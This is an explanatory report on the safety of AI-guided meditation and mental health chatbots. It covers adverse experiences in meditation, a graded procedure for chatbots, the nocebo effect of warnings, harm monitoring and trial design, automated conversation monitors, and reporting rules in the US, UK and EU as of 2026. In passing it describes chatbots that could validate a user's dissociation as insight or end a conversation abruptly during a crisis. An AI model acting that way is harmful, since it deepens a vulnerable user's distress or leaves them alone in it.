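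Therapy trials are the least reassuring for chatbots, because therapists can slow down or stop. In *Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (2024) surveyed 20 digital mental health experts in three rounds. Of the 18 who completed the last round, 89% agreed that distinguishing self-guided from clinician-guided treatment is very important when assessing adverse events.

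### From a breathing exercise to a loss of self

A chatbot may treat "help me relax before bed" and "help me understand why I no longer exist" as similar requests about meditation, even though their risks are very different.

A five-minute breathing exercise needs few precautions. In the trial of brief practices, meditators were no more likely to report distress than people who browsed the internet. The main precaution is to let people choose where to put their attention, because some panic when they focus on their breath.

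An AI system has no good evidence on which to design a retreat, with hours of practice a day, for someone alone at home. Baer and colleagues point out that none of the 60 meditators in the Brown interviews had taken an evidence-based mindfulness programme, so their difficulties are weak evidence against short, structured exercises. They are much better evidence about intensive practice, since most of the difficulties began during or just after a retreat.

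Reliving trauma can help when a therapist paces it, and few patients got worse in the trials of trauma-focused therapy. But a teacher in the Goenka tradition told Lindahl and colleagues that traumatic memories were extremely common in that practice, and that some students "totally decompensated", meaning they could no longer cope. Another meditator had debilitating flashbacks of childhood abuse, and a fellow practitioner told her they were "just part of the purification". A chatbot trained on meditation books and forums could easily offer the same explanation. The chatbot should not lead someone through a traumatic memory in detail unless a clinician has planned the treatment and is monitoring it.

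A loss of self is the hardest experience to interpret, because experienced teachers disagree. One Theravāda teacher called visions a "*big* red flag", while a Zen teacher told a student who had hallucinated that it was nothing and to let it go. The American psychiatric manual, DSM-5, does not count feelings of unreality as a disorder when meditators bring them on deliberately. It adds that some people who start this way lose control of the states and come to fear them.

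An AI system therefore shouldn't tell users that they have awakened or that they are psychotic. Solomonova and colleagues warn against forcing such experiences into a purely religious or purely medical framework. The user may also adopt the chatbot's interpretation instead of forming their own. Kim, Wang and colleagues raise this concern about AI-led journaling in *Reflective Agency*. They think it may shape how people understand themselves as well as support their reflection. The system can say that such experiences sometimes happen during meditation and can have other causes, then ask about sleep, fear and daily life, because the answers are more useful than a label for deciding what to do next.

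### A framework from teachers and clinicians

In *AI and Society*, Haberlin and colleagues (2026) propose a framework for AI-guided meditation based on interviews with 14 teachers and clinicians. The framework reserves some functions for humans, sets a crisis threshold and calls for content that practitioners have approved. It is untested, and although interviews can show which dangers practitioners worry about, they can't show that a tool built this way would harm fewer people.

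The three ideas are sensible but harder to apply than they sound. Approving the content works well for recordings, but not if a language model then rewrites it for each user, as in Wu and colleagues' system. Developers could instead have practitioners approve a limited set of variations, such as different lengths and a choice between attending to the breath, the feet or sounds. The tool would be less personalised, but Wu and colleagues' trial gives little reason to think this would matter for safety or mood.

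A crisis threshold is essential for emergencies, but it can miss slow deterioration. Someone who sleeps six hours on Monday, five on Tuesday and four on Wednesday might not cross it on any one day. Reserving a function for humans protects a user only if a human is available, so a tool that promises human support should list the hours when it is available.

Many developers don't report basic safeguards. *Mapping Technologies, Support Functions, Evaluation Outcomes, and Safety Governance* reviewed 24 reports on conversational AI for people with cancer. Only eight described what the system did in a crisis, and three described telling users they were talking to an AI. Some other projects may have taken these precautions without reporting them.

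### A graded procedure

The procedure below starts with the least demanding exercise and adds precautions as the practice gets longer or more intense. Evidence supports parts of it, but no trial has tested the whole sequence.

| Step | What the system should do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Find out what the user wants, whether such exercises have gone badly before, and how they are sleeping and coping now | Judgement, informed by weak predictors of distress |
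| Disclose | Say that it is an AI, that some people feel worse, and that stopping is fine | Judgement; the evidence on warnings is mixed |
| Start small | Offer five to ten minutes, with a choice of where to put attention | Evidence-based for length; judgement for the choice of exercise |
| Check in | Ask specific questions after the session and again the next day | Evidence-based for specific questions; judgement for timing |
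| Stop | End the practice if distress outlasts the session or the user loses sleep, control or the ability to function | Judgement, mainly from experienced teachers |
| Turn outward | Suggest food, a walk, company or an ordinary task | Judgement; experiments on distraction cover only low mood |
| Involve a person | Bring in a friend, teacher, doctor or emergency service, depending on severity | Judgement |

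An AI system should ask more questions before a more intensive practice. Before a five-minute exercise, it need only ask whether anything similar has upset the user before. If the user wants to meditate for an hour a day, it should also ask about past psychosis or mania, current suicidal thoughts, trauma, and whether they live alone. Because these answers predict bad experiences poorly, the system should use them mainly to choose a gentler exercise. Active psychosis, mania or suicidal intent is a reason to skip the exercise and find help.

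An AI system should limit how long a user practises, because there is little evidence for longer sessions with an AI. Ten minutes a day is a cautious start. If several sessions go well, the system might suggest fifteen or twenty minutes, but it shouldn't encourage a user to keep adding time just because the exercise feels good. Even an hour a day isn't a safe limit, since a quarter of the Brown meditators were practising an hour or less a day when their difficulties began.

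At each check-in, the system should ask about sleep, anxiety, unwanted memories, feelings of unreality and whether the user managed their usual activities. An open question such as "How was that?" would miss most problems, as the one asked after the eight-week courses did. The next-day check-in matters because distress might start overnight, which the trial of brief practices couldn't detect.

Distress alone isn't always a reason to stop a practice for good. In Taher and colleagues' survey, 89% of the experts agreed that short-term distress from facing painful feelings is part of therapy and shouldn't count as an adverse event, but 83% said it needs monitoring because it can lead to harm. If a user feels sad for ten minutes after a session and then has a normal evening, it is reasonable to try a shorter session the next day.

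Lindahl and colleagues found eleven criteria that meditators and teachers used to decide when to step in, including how distressing an experience was, how long it lasted, how much control the person had over it, whether they could doubt it, and whether it interfered with their life. One Theravāda teacher said that students who felt overwhelmed "for days on end" should leave a retreat. A chatbot can't see users every day as that teacher could see the students, so it should recommend stopping much sooner, certainly if the distress is still there the next morning.

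The same interviews added a criterion missing from earlier studies of religious experience and mental illness, namely whether the teacher had the skill and time to help. One teacher with 30 years in a monastery realised that a student's condition was, in the student's words, "way out of her level of expertise". AI developers should decide in advance which situations are beyond their system, because a chatbot can reply fluently and confidently even in those situations.

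These criteria are opinions. Interviewers didn't routinely ask about them, and nobody followed people over time to see whether intervening based on them improved outcomes. Many meditators said their symptoms eased when they practised less and came back when they resumed, which gives some support to stopping. Someone who has had a bad reaction should therefore not return to the same exercise as soon as they feel normal.

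Activities that direct attention outward are a better choice than another meditation, even one that an app labels "calming". In the laboratory, distraction improved the mood of people who were already low. But a patient in exposure therapy may be trying to learn that panic passes by itself, and a chatbot that distracts them every time could undermine the treatment. So the system should ask whether the user has a therapist and, if so, what the therapist advised.

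A person needs immediate human help if they intend to kill themselves, have stopped sleeping and feel elated, or believe that they can't be hurt. If someone has felt unreal for a day but can eat, sleep and doubt the experience, a doctor's appointment and a friend's company may be enough. A clinician who takes over should ask about the chatbot as well as the meditation. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) covers how and why a patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, their grasp of reality and risk, and the effect on their functioning.

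### A silent retreat at home

Suppose a man who lives alone and sleeps about five hours a night asks a chatbot to plan a seven-day silent retreat in his flat. He has used a meditation app a few times and wants to meditate for ten hours a day.

That is 70 hours of practice in a week, more than twice what participants in an ordinary eight-week course averaged in total. Loneliness predicted adverse experiences in both Healthy Minds studies, and the retreat would remove what company he has. He might also lose more sleep. Nobody would be there to notice if he came to harm, though none of this means he will.

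If a man asks an AI system to write a timetable for seven days of silence, the system should ask what he hopes the week will do for him. If he wants to sleep better or feel less alone, a week of silence is a poor way to do that. The system should also ask about past psychosis, mania, trauma and suicidal thoughts. Even if he reports none of these, it should decline to write the timetable and explain why in two or three sentences.

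It could then suggest a different plan for the week, with ten minutes of practice in the morning, a walk outside, a regular bedtime and a conversation with someone every day. A local meditation class would give him a teacher and company. If he still wants a retreat later, he could look for a short one with experienced staff who ask about his health before he books.

He does the silent retreat anyway, using a timetable from a website. On the third day he writes to the chatbot that his flat looks like a film set and that he doesn't feel real.

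The system should first find out whether he is in immediate danger. It should ask whether he is thinking of killing himself or hurting anyone, whether he thinks he can't be injured, and whether he hears voices telling him what to do. It should also ask when he last slept and ate, whether he has taken any drugs or new medication, and whether he can still consider that his impression might be wrong. If he is suicidal or has lost touch with reality, he needs emergency help now, and the system should help him get it before discussing meditation.

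Suppose instead that he is frightened, slept three hours and knows that the flat is real. The system should tell him to end the retreat, not just skip the next session. It should suggest that he turn on the lights, eat something and ring his sister, or anyone else he can reach, who could come over. It can say that this sometimes happens with long meditation and that lost sleep can contribute. It shouldn't promise that the feeling will pass by morning, because some of the Brown meditators' difficulties lasted for years.

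He might reply that he isn't frightened, that the experience is peaceful and he wants to go deeper. The advice should be the same, because dissociation can be a sign of lasting trouble even when it feels good. A chatbot that congratulated him on his insight could make it harder for him to stop.

The system should arrange to check in with the user that evening and the next morning. If he still feels unreal after a night's sleep, or couldn't sleep, he should speak to a doctor that day. If the feeling has gone, he should still talk to an experienced teacher or clinician before he meditates again. These times are judgements, and a teacher who knew him well might reasonably wait longer.

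### Do warnings cause the distress they describe?

People who expect a side effect are more likely to notice or develop it. This nocebo effect, the harmful counterpart of the placebo effect, is a good reason not to give every user a list of frightening symptoms. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox* reviewed research on communication in healthcare and found that detailed or warning-focused descriptions of drug side effects were consistently associated with more reported symptoms, even when patients took a placebo.

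Expectations may matter in psychological treatment too. *Leveraging expectation effects to improve outcomes* describes research on psychological treatments for pain in which patients who expected to stay the same or get worse were more likely to do badly. This doesn't prove that their pessimism caused the result, because some may have correctly expected little after earlier treatments hadn't helped.

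Experiments that randomly varied the warning are more reassuring. Holzhüter and Hamann (2020), in *Nocebo effects by providing informed consent in shared decision making?*, gave 51 psychiatric inpatients a placebo in place of their sleeping medication and told them it was a placebo. Those who got thorough information about adverse effects did not report significantly more impairment from the pill than those who got a simple explanation. But with about 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large difference, roughly 0.8 standard deviations.

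In a larger trial, 152 people with chronic back pain received a course of minimal acupuncture. According to *The association between perceived sensitivity to medicines, reported side effects*, those given an intense briefing about side effects reported no more of them than those given a regular briefing. Both groups got some warning, so the result suggests that a stronger warning did little extra harm, but it can't show what would have happened without any warning.

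Explaining a treatment beforehand can also help patients. *Pre-treatment consent framing shapes how laypeople evaluate CBT* cites recent trials in which better consent procedures improved patients' expectations and motivation. In *Optimized Informed Consent for Psychotherapy*, Gerke, Ladwig and colleagues (2022) designed a randomised trial around the dilemma that patients have a right to know about negative effects, but telling them might cause some of those effects.

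None of these experiments tested a chatbot's warning before a meditation. Whether to give one depends on how much distress it would cause and how much serious harm it would prevent. Suppose 10,000 people are about to start a long, intensive practice, and a warning raises the share who feel distressed for an hour from 4% to 5%, or 100 more people. If 10 of the 10,000 would otherwise have had a serious crisis, and the warning leads three of them to stop in time, most people would probably think it worthwhile. Before a five-minute breathing exercise, there might be no crisis to prevent, and the same warning would only do harm.

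A short exercise needs only a one-sentence warning, such as "Most people find this fine, but if it makes you feel worse, open your eyes and stop." An intensive practice needs a fuller explanation, including which changes should make the user stop and whom to contact. Telling people what to do if a practice goes badly seems more useful than listing everything that could happen, though this is also a judgement.

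### Screening and refusal

Screening can deny help to people who need it, such as the veterans with a psychiatric diagnosis who did better on the mindfulness courses than with usual care. This is a strong objection to blanket exclusions, but a much weaker one to giving the same people a shorter exercise and an extra check-in. Users may also learn to hide their history if answering honestly excludes them.

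Refusal has a related problem, because the user can go elsewhere. The man in the example found his timetable on a website. After one chatbot refuses, a user could try another that asks no questions, or reword the request in a new conversation. Nobody knows how often this happens with requests for intensive meditation, but it would be naive to assume that a refused user gives up.

How a system refuses also matters. *Governance-ready AI in mental health* cites research in which users experienced generic warnings and abrupt redirection as rejection, and recommends moving people towards human care without breaking off the conversation. For the man with the retreat plan, that means helping with the alternative week but still declining to write the 70-hour timetable, even if he could find a worse one elsewhere. A plan from a chatbot he has told about his sleep and loneliness might seem safer to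 him than one from a web page, and he might be more likely to follow it.

If he says he is going ahead anyway, the system can help him reduce the risk. It can urge him to keep his normal hours of sleep, eat properly, cut the practice to a fraction of what he planned and let someone call him every evening. This seems better than leaving him to follow his original plan without help, but no trial has settled the question, and some developers will worry that it amounts to approval.

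### Memory between sessions

The check-ins are of limited use if the system doesn't save the answers. On day three, a chatbot with no memory would receive a message about feeling unreal but have no record of the retreat, the poor sleep or the history he gave at the start, so it might suggest a meditation.

Jewell (2026), in *From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, argues that most AI mental health tools use memory to make conversations feel familiar, and that they should also use it to track change. A tool may store the fact that someone often talks about stress at work without recording whether the stress has got worse over the past month. Jewell proposes four kinds of memory: dated events, patterns that recur across sessions, stable facts about the person's life, and their current state, which takes priority in an emergency. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper has a commercial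 link to Yuna, the product it uses as its example, since it lists Yuna Health among its affiliations. But the paper cites evidence from human care that tracking symptoms between sessions improves outcomes and helps clinicians notice when treatment isn't working.

Jewell suggests that a system should treat a pattern as established only after it has recurred in several sessions and more than one source of evidence supports it. This is sensible for a habit such as expecting the worst, but a serious reaction to meditation should count the first time, because a second one could lead to another hospital admission.

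Remembering more about a user can make an AI system less safe. If a user has spent a week building a theory that they are a prophet, a system that stores this as fact may treat it as true at the start of the next conversation. Stored details about trauma or suicidal thoughts are also highly private. For introspective practices, it may be enough to record what the user did, for how long, how they slept, and any bad reaction. Jewell recommends that users be able to review and correct such records. Because people switch between tools and delete their histories, the system should still ask how much they have practised this week.

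### When a tool changes or disappears

Human therapists usually plan for the end of treatment, but an AI tool can disappear suddenly because a company has failed or a grant has run out. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, by Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026), is named for the distress, grief or anxiety that people may feel afterwards. The term also covers reactions to an update that changes how a tool responds. Some users of the companion app Replika, for instance, described loss and mourning after its makers removed certain intimate features.

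The paper sorts these events by whether the developer planned them and whether users got any notice. A developer may spend months planning a new model, then replace a familiar one without warning users. In a study that Kelly and colleagues cite, clients felt more prepared when they and the counsellor agreed to end counselling, and more disappointed and worried when the counsellor ended it. The comparison with AI is plausible, but the paper is a viewpoint, and its authors acknowledge that the risks remain hypothetical. Symptoms that return after a tool closes may also be an ordinary relapse.

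They recommend advance notice, a gradual reduction where possible, a summary of what the user has learned, and earlier referral for people at high risk. Teaching users from the start to practise without the tool would probably also help, since they would lose less if it closed. A tool that can close at any time shouldn't be the only support for someone in the middle of an intensive practice.

Safety rules can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the man reports feeling unreal, and the chatbot tells him to stop meditating, gives him a telephone number and ends the conversation. Within a minute, he has lost his practice and the only company he had that day. The system should end the exercise but keep talking with him, about everyday things if necessary, until he has reached another person.

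## How should harms be monitored and reported?

A chatbot's check-ins can protect the person who answers them, but they don't show whether the tool harms people in general. To find that out, someone has to ask many users the same questions, compare their answers with those of people who didn't use the tool, and publish the result. Most trials of AI wellbeing tools left out at least one of these steps.

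### Asking everyone, on a schedule

*Adverse event assessment in a parenting programme* (Frantz, Foran et al., 2024) describes three studies in which researchers developed a system for monitoring harms from a group course. The course was for parents of young children with behaviour problems in Moldova, North Macedonia and Romania. In the first study, the researchers asked a single open question, and only 6% of parents gave a valid answer. They then switched to a checklist of 12 problems. In the final trial of 823 participants, the response rate was 100%.

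Parents filled in the checklist before the course, after the first, third and fifth sessions, and a year later. The answers from before the course show which problems already existed. Anyone who reported a moderate or severe problem had a follow-up interview. Staff reported any adverse event to the local lead investigator within 24 hours, and the investigator decided whether anyone was in danger and whether the course had caused the event.

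After the first session, 10% of participants reported at least one adverse event, compared with 7% after the third and 4% after the fifth. None of the events during the course was serious, and the investigators attributed none of them to the course. This is a little surprising, because they had predicted that the course would cause some short-lived problems, such as arguments between parents about new rules. These may have been too mild to count, but the investigators were also judging their own programme. The 100% figure covers only the families who took part at each point.

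An AI wellbeing tool could easily copy most of this monitoring. A reasonable schedule for checking on users would be before the first exercise, the next day, after one week and four weeks, and three months later. If a user reports bad sleep, the tool should ask how many nights it lasted, how bad it was, and whether it stopped them from working or looking after themselves.

Monitoring should include people who quit. Suppose 1,000 people start using an app and 300 leave. If 4% of those who stay and 10% of those who leave are harmed, the true rate is 5.8%, but a survey inside the app would show 4%. The developer therefore needs permission at the start to contact people after they leave, and should publish how many of them replied.

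Someone then has to judge what caused each serious case. Two clinicians who don't work for the developer could do this separately, considering the timing, what happened when the person stopped or resumed using the tool, and other possible explanations. Even if single cases are judged carefully, a comparison group is still needed. Frantz and colleagues cite a trial of home visits to families that found 12 cases of severe risk, such as a suicidal caregiver, in the group that got the visits and 12 in the control group. Without the control group, the cases among visited families might have looked alarming.

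### Choosing the questions

None of the main harm questionnaires was made for chatbots, but each has parts worth borrowing.

| Instrument | Main strength | Main weakness for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Britton's 44-item interview | Covers cause, duration and effect on functioning for each experience | Needs a trained interviewer |
| The shorter checklist from the same research | Quick enough for national surveys | Handles symptoms that last less than a day poorly |
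| Inventory of Meditation Experiences | Covers unusual experiences, including pleasant ones | Its "adverse effects" include anything unpleasant |
| Negative Effects Questionnaire | Covers problems with treatment itself, such as dependence | Has little on altered states, and relies on users to judge the cause |

A developer could monitor harms in two stages. Every user would answer about a dozen specific questions, and the developer would offer a fuller interview to anyone who reported impairment. Frantz and colleagues note that most existing questionnaires for psychotherapy have 16 to 147 items, which is too many to repeat every week. The short questionnaire should cover sleep, anxiety, unwanted memories, feelings of unreality and daily functioning, because specific questions reveal problems that an open question misses. It should also include a few questions about chatbots, such as whether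 the user has stayed up late to keep talking to one or has come to think that it is conscious.

As in the trial of brief practices, the main questions shouldn't mention the tool, so that people on a waiting list can answer them too. Questions about whether the tool caused any harm can come afterwards, for users only.

Researchers also need to report what they find in a standard way. CONSORT, the main guidelines for reporting randomised trials, has had an extension on harms since 2004, which Junqueira and colleagues updated in *CONSORT Harms 2022*. It recommends that researchers explain how they looked for harms and how they decided what caused them, and that they give results for each trial group. Readers can then tell whether researchers who report no harms asked every participant or just received no complaints. Frantz and colleagues take their terms from the CONSORT guidance and also count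 burdens, such as the time a course takes.

### What the experts agreed on

Taher and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt drug safety rules to digital mental health treatments by surveying experts. They turned the experts' opinions into 64 statements, which the experts rated twice, the second time after seeing how the others had voted. At least 80% of the 18 experts who finished agreed on each of 41 statements.

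All 18 panel members wanted journals to require guidelines for reporting adverse events, and 17 said the field lacked clear guidance on what to collect. Seventeen also thought the usual definition of a serious adverse event, which comes from drug trials, didn't suit mental health treatment. It includes birth defects, for instance, but not suicide attempts. The panel wanted it to include suicide attempts, increased self-harm, and serious effects on mood, behaviour or functioning. Sixteen would add any harm that lasts more than six months. They disagreed about briefer events, and half rejected counting a panic attack as serious.

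The panel's view that short-term distress needs monitoring but isn't an adverse event is harder to put into practice, because nobody knows when the distress occurs whether it will pass. If a tool doesn't record the distress, researchers can't check later whether it passed. Frantz and colleagues have a better solution, which is to list the expected problems before a trial begins, then record them when they occur and label them as expected.

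The panel's agreement is useful evidence of what professionals think, but it doesn't show that their proposals would catch more harm. Seventeen of the original 20 panelists worked in the UK, and the team recruited researchers, clinicians and regulatory consultants, not patients. Several of the paper's authors worked for companies that sell digital mental health products.

### Warning the therapist

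Monitoring can also help the person who is getting worse, if someone acts on the results. In the best-studied system, which the psychologist Michael Lambert helped develop, patients fill in a short questionnaire before each session. Software compares their scores with the usual progress of people who started at a similar level, and warns the therapist if a patient is doing much worse than expected.

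Shimokawa, Lambert and Smart (2010) pooled six trials. Among patients who went off track, about 20% had deteriorated by the end of ordinary therapy, compared with about 9% when their therapists got warnings. When therapists also got tools for working out what was wrong, such as a questionnaire about the patient's relationship with them, the rate was about 6%.

These effects are large, but they come from the team that developed the system, and the same questionnaire both triggered the warnings and measured the outcome. Patients might also answer differently if they know their therapist sees the scores. De Jong and colleagues (2021) found much smaller benefits when they pooled 58 studies of various feedback systems. Symptoms improved by an extra 0.15 standard deviations on average, and by 0.17 among patients who were off track. So feedback probably helps a little in general, and may prevent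 much deterioration when therapists have a clear plan for responding.

An AI tool can collect scores more often than a clinic, but its alerts only help if someone receives them. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Grando and Solomonides, 2026) describes a fictional patient, Nico, who leaves hospital with a chatbot as his main support. His messages grow more hopeless over several weeks, but the monitoring system generates no alert, and his care team can't see what he has told the chatbot. His case shows why a developer should test every step from the user's message to an alert reaching someone who has time to call.

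### What AI developers can add

A company with a million users can run trials that a university can't afford. To test a new guided meditation, it could ask for volunteers, give the meditation to a random half of them now and to the rest a month later, and ask both halves the same questions. If more people in the first half felt unreal or slept badly, the meditation would be the likely cause.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the increase. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of distress in the two groups, the usual formula is:

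people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 4% to 5%:

7.85 × (0.0384 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 6,700

The trial therefore needs answers from about 13,500 people in total. If a quarter of the participants never reply, the company has to enrol about 18,000. To detect a rise from 4% to 4.5%, it would need about 25,500 respondents per group. Few meditation trials have anywhere near 18,000 participants, but that is less than 2% of a million users.

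The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can randomise how it responds to requests for a meditation, though not who makes them. Half of these users might get a five-minute exercise and a check-in the next day, while the other half get the usual reply. The trial would show which response was safer, but not whether either was safer than no meditation. Participants should know they are in a trial, both groups must keep access to crisis help, and someone outside the company should have the power to stop the trial.

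Developers can also use software to review conversations. Szoke's *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* reports a test of one such monitor, ASTRA. It uses an OpenAI model to read a whole conversation and label eight kinds of risk, such as a user's thoughts of self-harm or a chatbot's failure to respond to them properly. The team tested it on 100 conversations that three clinicians had invented. Measured against human ratings, its accuracy was above 90% in every category, but its sensitivity ranged from 55% to 100%, which means that it missed almost half of the cases in the worst category.

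As with OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis, false alarms matter a great deal when the problem is rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful reply, and a monitor catches 55% of these but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 550 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones. If the developer knows the monitor's error rates, it can correct for them:

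true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives (2.053% − 2%) ÷ (55% − 2%), or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the developer wrongly believed the false-positive rate was 2.1%, the formula would give a negative rate. Nobody can measure an error rate that precisely with 100 conversations. For rare harms, then, people need to check random samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and the developer should publish the results of both checks.

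Comparing randomised groups requires a less accurate monitor, because one that makes the same mistakes in both groups will still show which has more problems. The comparison becomes unreliable if one group uses a new model whose phrasing changes the monitor's errors. No monitor can detect problems that users don't mention in their messages, such as lying awake after a meditation, so these will appear only in a survey.

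Privacy is the strongest objection to automated review, which scans people's most intimate conversations, sometimes with another company's model. Users who know this may hide the thoughts the review is meant to detect. But in the Swedish trial, encrypting participants' conversations prevented staff from checking for bad replies.

A fair compromise might be to ask everyone the survey questions, scan conversations only for a few serious dangers, and let a person read a transcript only with the user's consent or in an emergency. The developer could delete the rest of the monitoring data after a fixed period and publish only totals. This would miss some harm, which is probably acceptable for a relaxation app. A product that treats suicidal people needs closer supervision, and users should know about it before they start.

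When developers learn of a serious case, they should save the conversation with the user's permission, record which model and settings produced it, and have an outside clinician review it. Without these records, the problem may be impossible to reproduce once an update replaces the model.

### Who must report what at the end of 2026

In the US, the duty to report harm depends mainly on what a company says its product is for. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device. Its maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days. But the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition by November 2025, according to its *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). After the FDA published a discussion paper in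 August 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, which the FDA doesn't review. The FDA's current policy, *General Wellness* (January 2026), applies to low-risk products that make only general claims, such as those about relaxation, stress or sleep. The agency doesn't intend to enforce its medical device rules for these products, including the duty to report harm. An app that claims to treat an anxiety disorder isn't covered by the policy, but one that coaches breathing techniques and says they "may help living well with migraine headaches" can be.

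The test for low risk is poorly suited to AI. It excludes products that are invasive or implanted, or whose technology could be dangerous without regulation. Its examples, which include lasers, sunlamps and electrical brain stimulation, don't help a developer decide whether a chatbot that leads hours of meditation is low-risk.

The policy could even discourage monitoring. Under it, a product is not a wellness product if its alerts recommend "specific clinical action", though the product may suggest that seeing a professional could help. This passage follows a discussion of sensors that measure signs such as blood pressure, so it may not be aimed at chatbots. A cautious company could still decide that asking users fewer questions about their symptoms is legally safest.

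FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* changes no rules, but it invited comments until 19 October 2026 on monitoring products after they go on sale. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That approach makes sense for software that changes every few months, but only if the monitoring works. At the 2025 meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later.

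States have moved faster, mostly on companion chatbots, which are designed for continuing, human-like relationships with users. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found laws in force in New York, California and Hawaii, and nine more that take effect in 2027. New York's law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). California, Oregon and Washington also require operators to disclose how many such referrals they made in the previous year (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

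These are counts of referrals and don't measure harm. If an operator reports 50,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, or it may have more users or a more sensitive detector. The man who felt unreal on the third day of his home retreat would not be in the figures, because he never mentioned suicide or self-harm.

Laws on AI therapy mostly restrict what companies can offer. *AI-Enabled Psychotherapy Chatbots* (Worst Pills, Best Pills, 2026) describes an Illinois law of August 2025 that bans the use of AI for independent therapeutic decisions, even if the patient consents. The ban may prevent some harm, but it doesn't produce information about harm. The newest state laws focus on children. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a California law from September 2026 that requires operators to either determine every user's age or give everyone the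 protections meant for minors.

The UK and the EU also base their device rules on the maker's stated purpose. Makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in the UK, or to national authorities in the EU, usually within 15 days. Both sets of rules generally exclude wellness software, and Taher and colleagues cite meditation apps for the general public as an example.

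Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These include deaths and serious harm to health that the model led to, directly or indirectly.

| Product | What the company must report | To whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
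| Medical device, US | Deaths, serious injuries, dangerous malfunctions | FDA | In force, but with no authorised generative AI therapy chatbot |
| Low-risk wellness product, US | Nothing under the device rules | Nobody | Current FDA policy |
| Companion chatbot, California | Number of crisis referrals, safety protocols | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Law in force; reports start in July 2027 |
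| Companion chatbot, Oregon or Washington | Number of crisis referrals, safety protocols | The public | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Medical device, UK | Serious incidents | MHRA | In force |
| Medical device, EU | Serious incidents | National authorities | In force |
| Most capable general-purpose models, EU | Serious incidents | AI Office | In force |

### The gap for general-purpose chatbots

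ChatGPT can lead the same meditation as a wellness app and hold much the same conversation as a therapy chatbot, but OpenAI doesn't sell it specifically for either purpose. The chair of FDA's 2025 meeting opened by saying it would not focus on broadly available AI tools. In *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue that everyday use of chatbots for emotional support complicates the idea of "intended use" that FDA's rules depend on.

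State laws may close part of the gap. Gluck thinks California's definition of a companion chatbot could cover general assistants, because it depends on what a system can do. Oregon's definition is narrower and covers only systems that simulate a relationship, remember the user, carry on a personal dialogue and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. A next-day check-in after a meditation could count as such a question. That alone wouldn't make an assistant a companion, but a company's lawyers might still prefer to leave out the check-in, which would be bad for safety.

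Even where these laws apply, they produce only counts of crisis referrals. Of the rules in the table, only the EU's requires reports of actual harm from general-purpose chatbots. It covers only serious harm, and companies can report only the harm they know about. A company that never asks users how they are will mostly learn of harm from lawsuits and newspapers.

Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, written by several researchers who study delusional conversations with chatbots, recommends separate legal categories for therapy products and general-purpose models, mandatory reports on safety tests, and access for outside auditors. Companies reasonably worry that a general-purpose model could count as a medical device whenever someone tells it about a bad day. At the FDA meeting, Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness chatbot, argued that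 existing rules already address the main risks of low-risk products. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research argued that the categories overlap and that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis.

Zuckerman has the better argument about users, but that doesn't mean every chatbot needs FDA approval. A lighter requirement could apply to any chatbot with more than a certain number of users, whatever its stated purpose. The company would have to report serious harms it learns about and survey a random sample of users once a year. This would cost a large developer very little and probably reveal more than a count of hotline messages.

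### A shared register

Reports of harm from chatbots are scattered among companies, courts, clinics and the press. At the FDA meeting, Rebecca Haigler and Morgan Bailie of the firm Healthsperien called for a national registry to track how AI mental health tools perform in real use. A shared register of digital adverse events could also cover general-purpose chatbots and accept reports from users, families and clinicians as well as companies.

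The UK already has a similar system for medical products, the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Anyone can use it to report a suspected side effect, and patients are more likely than professionals to report psychiatric ones. But 15 of the 18 experts on Taher and colleagues' panel had not known that the scheme covered digital mental health treatments. A new register would need a link inside the chatbot, or hardly anyone would use it.

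The panel agreed that a report should give the severity, the duration, whether the person stopped treatment, and a free-text description. The other fields below are suggestions based on the evidence about meditation, therapy and chatbots.

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product, model version and date | The company may have changed the model since |
| What the person was doing, and for how long | A five-minute exercise and a ten-hour day carry different risks |
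| What happened, in the reporter's own words | A fixed list can miss a new kind of harm |
| Severity, duration and effect on daily life | These separate a bad evening from lasting harm |
| Whether the person stopped, and what happened if they resumed | A problem that returns is stronger evidence of cause |
| Sleep, drugs, medication and earlier illness | Each could be another explanation |
| Who is reporting, and whether they have seen the conversation | A relative's guess and a saved log deserve different weight |
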